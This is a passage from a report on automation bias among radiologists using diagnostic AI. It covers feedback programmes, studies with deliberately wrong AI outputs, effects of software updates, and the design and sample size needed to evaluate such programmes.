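In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt designed to make physicians in Pakistan examine ChatGPT's recommendations more carefully when these were likely to be wrong. According to the trial's registration by the Lahore University of Management Sciences, the prompt combines a reminder of the model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. It gives physicians no information about their own past decisions, so any benefit would be evidence for a better display but would not show whether individual feedback works.

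Other trials from Pakistan involved physicians who had completed training in AI, but did not test the training itself. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* trained all 60 of its participants and then examined how access to a language model affected their reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial of deliberately wrong advice described earlier, also had no untrained group. The courses also taught physicians about language models in general, so a physician could complete one without learning how often he or she had accepted a wrong answer.

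### When the record shows a disagreement

A feedback programme has to store what the AI reported and what the radiologist decided, and knowing that this record exists could affect how radiologists use the AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, in each of four sessions at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis because he or she had not fully believed the cover story and had not noticed what they said about keeping the results.

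The researchers chose each "normal" or "abnormal" result instead of using a real AI system, and made 12 of the 90 wrong. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. The table gives the error rates for the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

| Session | Cancers not followed up when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Unnecessary follow-up when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
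|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists made fewer errors when they believed the result would be deleted. The difference was statistically significant for unnecessary follow-up (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues attribute it to reluctance to disagree with the AI when the disagreement will be recorded. The effect was small compared with that of the wrong output itself, and it is based on few readings. Five radiologists read eight X-rays with false alarms, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings out of 40.

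The researchers had also told the radiologists that they would compare each person's performance with that of the others. They said this only to encourage effort and never made the comparison. The radiologists expected to be compared, but still missed about ten times as many cancers when the AI wrongly called the X-ray normal as they had without AI. They had this expectation in every session, so it may have prevented some errors, but it clearly did not prevent most of them.

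The experiment involved no feedback, and none of the radiologists risked a lawsuit. It is relevant to a departmental programme because keeping records may conflict with encouraging independent judgement. A radiologist who knows that the department counts disagreements with the AI may find it safer to agree. Departments still need the records to find shared errors. They could keep the audit data apart from the patient's file and tell radiologists that a justified disagreement will count in their favour, though no trial has tested either measure.

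### Changing when the output appears

A department could try to reduce over-reliance without individual feedback by hiding the AI output until the physician has recorded a first read. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about a problem before they can accept someone else's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software for security flaws, cites earlier work in which deciding first reduced over-reliance.

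The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists who first read the images on their own followed incorrect AI output almost as often as when they saw it from the start. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians received AI advice either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than physicians using conventional reference materials, but average performance does not show which order leaves more errors that the physician and the AI share.

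Making a first read without AI does not prevent harmful switches either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The important distinction was whether an estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold, correcting an error in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. In the first round of the prostate experiment, by contrast, 29 switches were helpful and eight were harmful. The difference may be partly due to how often each AI was wrong.

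In both experiments, participants seldom changed an answer they had already recorded. The pathologists crossed the threshold to agree with the AI in 12% of assessments, and the radiologists switched in 20% of the cases in which they had disagreed with it. Recording a first read may therefore preserve both correct and incorrect answers. This was a net disadvantage for the prostate radiologists, who rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. It might work better for inexperienced readers who accept nearly everything the software proposes.

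The content of the display may have more influence than its timing. In the language-model study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians followed advice much more often, right or wrong, when they judged that a source supported it. In Bernstein's experiment, misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes. The boxes appeared only on X-rays that the AI called abnormal, so they can't have pointed to the cancers it had missed. Bernstein's group suggests that the boxes saved the radiologists effort, which they could then put into the other images. But that session always came last, so the radiologists may have missed less because they had become familiar with the X-rays.

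The measured effects of feedback and display order on radiologists are both close to zero, and both are uncertain. Feedback requires verified errors for each reader, while a change in display order applies to everyone immediately. However, making a first read before seeing the AI output takes longer. On the repeated prostate scans, radiologists took a median of 145 seconds with a first read and 116 seconds when they saw the AI output from the start. They also reported slightly more confidence when they saw the output from the start, though they were no more accurate.

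A department unwilling to spend this time on every scan could require a first read for a random sample. That would still provide the data for individual feedback and show whether a group of readers tends to accept too much advice or too little. The prostate experiment is a reason not to assume the answer, since a programme designed to make those eight radiologists more sceptical would have addressed eight of their 203 errors and might well have added to the other 195.

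## Checking whether the programme works

A department that starts a feedback programme will probably see some of its figures improve whether or not the programme works. Readers with the worst results tend to do better the following year by chance, and others may try harder because they know their results are being measured. Comparing the department's own figures before and after the programme starts cannot separate these changes from an effect of the feedback, and the prostate experiment has the same limitation.

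### When the worst readers improve by chance

Linder (2016), in *Moving the mean with feedback*, retells a story in which a flight instructor told the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that pilots nearly always flew better after criticism of a bad manoeuvre. Kahneman had a group of officers each throw two coins at a target behind their backs. Those who missed widely at first generally came closer on the second throw, and those who had come close generally did worse. An extreme result is partly luck, which seldom repeats, so the next result tends to be nearer the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

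Suppose 16 radiologists have identical habits and accept 40% of wrong AI outputs. Each sees 30 verified wrong outputs a year. The department ranks them after the first year and sends out reports that have no effect.

| Readers, ranked by first-year result | Wrong outputs accepted, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Worst four | 61 of 120 (51%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| Middle eight | 96 of 240 (40%) | 96 of 240 (40%) |
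| Best four | 35 of 120 (29%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| All 16 | 192 of 480 (40%) | 192 of 480 (40%) |

The worst four seem to have improved by 11 percentage points, as much as a successful programme could realistically achieve. Real readers differ in their true rates, so the worst four would not fall all the way back to the average. If true rates had a standard deviation of 11 points around the 40% average, the worst four would typically score about 57% in the first year and 50% in the second, without any change in their true rates.

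If the worst readers improve while the department's average stays the same, the change may be due to chance. Feedback can also cause this pattern. Linder describes a "boomerang effect", in which doctors who learn that they order fewer scans than their colleagues feel free to order more. A department can tell the two apart with a comparison group, because chance would make the best readers decline equally in both groups, while a boomerang effect would make those who received reports decline further. Without a comparison group, the department can at least identify the worst readers from half of the first year's cases and measure their starting rate on the other half.

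### Four other failures and their signs

Readers who learn to reject more of the AI's wrong advice may also reject more of its correct advice. Because the AI is usually right, a small rise in those rejections can cancel the gain. Consider a radiologist who reads 3,000 images a year with software that is wrong on 120. The radiologist's first read is right on 72 of those 120 and wrong on 144 of the other 2,880. After feedback, the radiologist accepts wrong advice on 20% of the 72 images instead of 35%, which prevents about 11 errors, but rejects correct advice on 35% of the 144 instead of 25%, which adds about 14. The department should convert both rates into errors per year before deciding whether the reader has improved.

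Readers can also improve their scores by remembering the answers, which has probably happened if they do better on images they have seen before but not on new ones. A programme that shows readers the altered outputs after each planted-error test cannot reuse those images to measure progress. It needs two versions of the test with different images, and half the readers need to take each version first so that a difference in difficulty is not mistaken for learning. Readers may also become suspicious of the AI only during tests, in which case their scores improve but shared errors remain as common in ordinary work.

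A fall in submissions to the case conference could mean that readers make fewer errors or that they have stopped reporting them. The department's own searches can help show which. If submissions drop from 20 a quarter to five, but a second algorithm still finds as many missed nodules per 1,000 X-rays as before, readers have probably stopped reporting. The coordinator should also count how many people submit cases, because three people can keep the total steady after everyone else has stopped.

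Finally, feedback reports may arrive too late to be useful. A study of Google's mammography AI in British screening used 39 months of follow-up to establish who had cancer (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). By then, a hospital might have replaced the software. A department can track the median number of days from reading to feedback, and the share of reported cases from the current software version. Older cases can still teach readers about images, but they may be poor evidence of what the current software misses.

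### When an update changes the AI's errors

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations, which included 937 cancers diagnosed at screening or before the next round. The older version scored 205 of these cancers below 10, the highest score, and the newer version scored 159 below 10. This was a clear improvement, but although the update raised 81 cancers to 10, it lowered 35 that had previously scored 10. Those 35 made up about a fifth of the cancers that the newer version scored below 10.

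This exchange may not show in the total. Among the 200 interval cancers, the number with the highest score went from 90 to 89, although 47 cancers moved into or out of that category. Larsen and colleagues did not check where the software marked the breast, and some of the interval cancers may have been invisible at screening. No radiologist read the images with either version, so the study measured changes in the software's scores, not in how readers used them.

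The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT. When a hospital ran the old and new versions on the same scans, they found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change follow-up. After such an update, Dr Ellis's report could contain outdated figures on the nodules that the software leaves unmarked, and Dr Ellis could be double-checking the wrong places.

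Upgrading imaging equipment can have a similar effect even if the AI stays the same. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that an AI system's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. Setting a new threshold reduced the rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* attributes the change to an update of the AI, which might lead a department to log only AI updates when it should also log scanner upgrades.

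British departments must keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-ray images, including the current version and the year it was installed. Feedback reports can include the same information. Before a new version goes live, the department can test it on stored cases with known answers. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes how Taib's group ran two versions of Lunit's mammography software on 600 cases from the PERFORMS scheme. The area under the curve was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer one, not a significant difference.

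Similar totals do not guarantee similar errors, as the Norwegian results illustrate. The department should list the cases on which the two software versions differ and show readers some of them before they start using the new version. It should then start a new series of comparative figures. The radiology societies recommend checking software again with each new version, and at least once a year when continuous monitoring is not possible.

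### A comparison that is fair to the programme

The evaluation should count how often physicians accept wrong advice and reject right advice, but these counts are not enough. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues point out in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that wrong advice can still prompt a clinician to order a test that helps the patient. For example, a radiologist might delete a nodule from their findings because the AI did not mark it, yet recommend another X-ray in six weeks. This would count as over-reliance, although the patient might still receive a timely diagnosis.

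The department also needs to measure sensitivity and specificity against the reference standard, along with reading time and the rate of recall or follow-up scans. Detection and recall should be reported together because radiologists can find more cancers by recalling more women. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it, so the extra cancers did not come from recalling more women. However, the radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

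A comparison group can considerably change the apparent size of an effect. Linder and his colleagues tested ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions in 47 American practices. The prescribing rate fell from 20% to 4% in practices with monthly peer comparison, and from 24% to 13% in practices without any of the interventions. Linder attributes the second drop to doctors knowing that researchers were observing them. The drop with peer comparison was 16 percentage points, only five more than the drop without any intervention.

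A department could randomly choose half of its readers to receive individual reports and give the others theirs a year later. Everyone can attend the same conferences, so this would test only what the reports add. Readers will probably talk to each other about the reports, which would make the effect look smaller.

Randomising whole hospitals avoids most of this problem. *Development and validation of a prediction model for adenoma detection* describes an American colonoscopy trial in which researchers recorded ordinary practice at every centre, then randomly assigned centres to a quality programme or to no intervention. If every hospital wants the programme, the organisers can randomise when each one starts. For example, six hospitals could record their usual practice for six months, after which two would start the programme every six months. Hospitals still waiting serve as the comparison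 for those that have started. If all six install an AI update on the same day, its effect will appear in both groups.

The analysis has to include everyone assigned to receive feedback. *Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection* compared 17 trained endoscopists with 100 randomly selected untrained ones. The researchers started with 34 candidates for training but excluded 11 who missed a session and six who had no earlier results. People who attend every session may be more motivated than average, so excluding the absentees could make the trained group look better even if the training did nothing.

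Before the first report goes out, the department should write down its main outcome, the cases and readers it will include, the date of the analysis and how it will handle software updates. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever result looks best. If it tests six independent outcomes and the programme affects none of them, there is a 26% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

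### How many readers the evaluation needs

Suppose that readers accept 40% of wrong AI outputs, and that the department hopes to reduce this to 30%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If all readings were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353.

These are 353 readings in which the AI was wrong, not 353 scans. They are not independent, because a reader who accepts one wrong output is more likely than average to accept another. The intraclass correlation measures how similar each reader's responses are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (each reader always responds the same way). An assumed value of 0.05 corresponds to the standard deviation of 11 points between readers in the earlier example.

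If each reader does *m* readings and the intraclass correlation is *ρ*, the required number of readings grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the design effect. With 30 readings per reader and *ρ* = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. Each group then needs about 865 readings rather than 353, which takes 29 readers.

| Fall in acceptance of wrong output | Readings per group if independent | Readings per group at 30 per reader | Readers per group |
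|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 35% | 1,468 | 3,596 | 120 |
| 40% to 30% | 353 | 865 | 29 |
| 40% to 25% | 149 | 365 | 13 |
| 40% to 20% | 78 | 192 | 7 |

The formula is somewhat optimistic with few readers, as in the last two rows. A fall of ten points is also ambitious. The median improvement in the feedback trials Cochrane reviewed was only 2.7 points, or 4.3 points in an earlier edition of the review that *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* cites.

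Showing each reader more images would reduce the number of readers needed, but even with unlimited images the trial would need about 18 per group, because one reader's extra images give no information about how other readers behave. The trial would also have to recruit more readers than the analysis needs. In *Effect of an E-learning resource on endoscopists’ proximal serrated polyp detection rate*, researchers randomised 175 endoscopists but analysed 116, after some declined to take part and others performed too few procedures. At that rate, a trial that needs 58 readers should start with about 88.

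Randomising by hospital further raises the number of readers needed, because readers at one hospital share training, equipment and habits. With ten readers per hospital and a correlation of just 0.01 between readings by different people at the same hospital, the design effect rises to 1 + 29 × 0.05 + 30 × 9 × 0.01 = 5.15, and each group needs about 61 readers at six hospitals. The German screening study was about the size of two such groups, with 119 radiologists at 12 sites.

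### What one department can find out

A department with 16 readers could put eight in each group and, with 30 wrong outputs per reader, have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement with those outputs from 40% to about 22%. A non-significant result would be compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or moderate harm. The department can find out whether reports arrive on time and whether readers carry out the agreed actions, and it may notice a very large change in test results. It can't expect to show that the feedback caused a moderate change or reduced missed cancers.

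Individual results take even longer to become reliable. *Correlation between adenoma detection rate and other quality indicators* argues that an endoscopist needs at least 300 consecutive colonoscopies for a reliable adenoma detection rate, and only three endoscopists in the study had that many. A radiologist who sees 30 verified wrong AI outputs a year would need ten years to reach 300.

Missed cancers are the hardest outcome to study because they are rare. In the Norwegian data, the older software gave a cancer less than the highest score in about 17 of every 10,000 examinations. If each of these counted as a wrong output, collecting 353 independent readings of wrong outputs would require about 200,000 examinations per group. False alarms are far more frequent. The newer version gave the highest score to about 1,000 of every 10,000 mammograms from women with no cancer diagnosis before the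 next round. A single department could therefore learn fairly quickly whether its readers follow false alarms, but it would still know almost nothing about whether they overlook cancers that the AI also missed.

Pooling results across hospitals would provide more readers and more AI errors, but the errors may not be comparable. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three devices and found large differences in performance (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). If the hospitals with feedback had newer machines, pooled results could make an effect of the equipment look like an effect of the programme. Analysts should compare results within each hospital, or among hospitals with the same equipment and software version, before combining them. A shared registry could collect the details needed for these comparisons.

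Planted-error tests make it practical to test each reader before and after the feedback and to adjust for the first result, so the trial needs fewer readers. With 43 usable wrong outputs in each test, and assuming that readers' habits are otherwise stable, it would need about 14 readers per group instead of 29. Two departments with 16 readers each could together run a trial of this size and learn whether feedback changes how radiologists respond to AI in a test. It makes sense to establish this before a much larger study of patients.

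### Continuing, changing or stopping

The department should agree on its criteria before it sees the results. The thresholds below are suggestions that no trial has tested.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Estimated errors fall more than in the comparison group, and reading time and follow-up scans stay within agreed limits | Continue |
| Readers accept less wrong advice but reject more right advice, with no fall in total errors | Rewrite the reports to emphasise the rejected advice |
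| Test scores improve only on repeated images | Replace the images and disregard the gain |
| Submissions halve for two quarters while searches find as many errors as before | Ask readers why, and check that managers have not used the records against anyone |
| Half of the cases in the reports come from an earlier software version | Shorten the reporting cycle or drop the old cases |
| Estimated errors rise relative to the comparison group in two successive rounds | Stop the individual reports |
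| After two years, pooled results rule out a benefit large enough to justify the work | Stop the individual reports |

Most single departments will get an uncertain result. They could continue the programme for a second year if the reports take little time and there are no signs of harm, preferably while contributing their data to a pooled evaluation. Without pooled data, a department should set an end date so that an inconclusive programme doesn't run indefinitely.

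A sudden change in results may also come from the software. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of disagreement between readers and AI rising from 3% to 8% over two successive audits, which could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. In a department with a feedback programme, disagreement may also rise because readers have become more sceptical. If readers who receive no feedback also disagree more often, the department should investigate the software or scanners before it changes the reports.

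Searching for shared errors would be worthwhile even if the individual reports stopped. A patient whose missed nodule is found can still be treated, whether or not the radiologist reads later X-rays differently.
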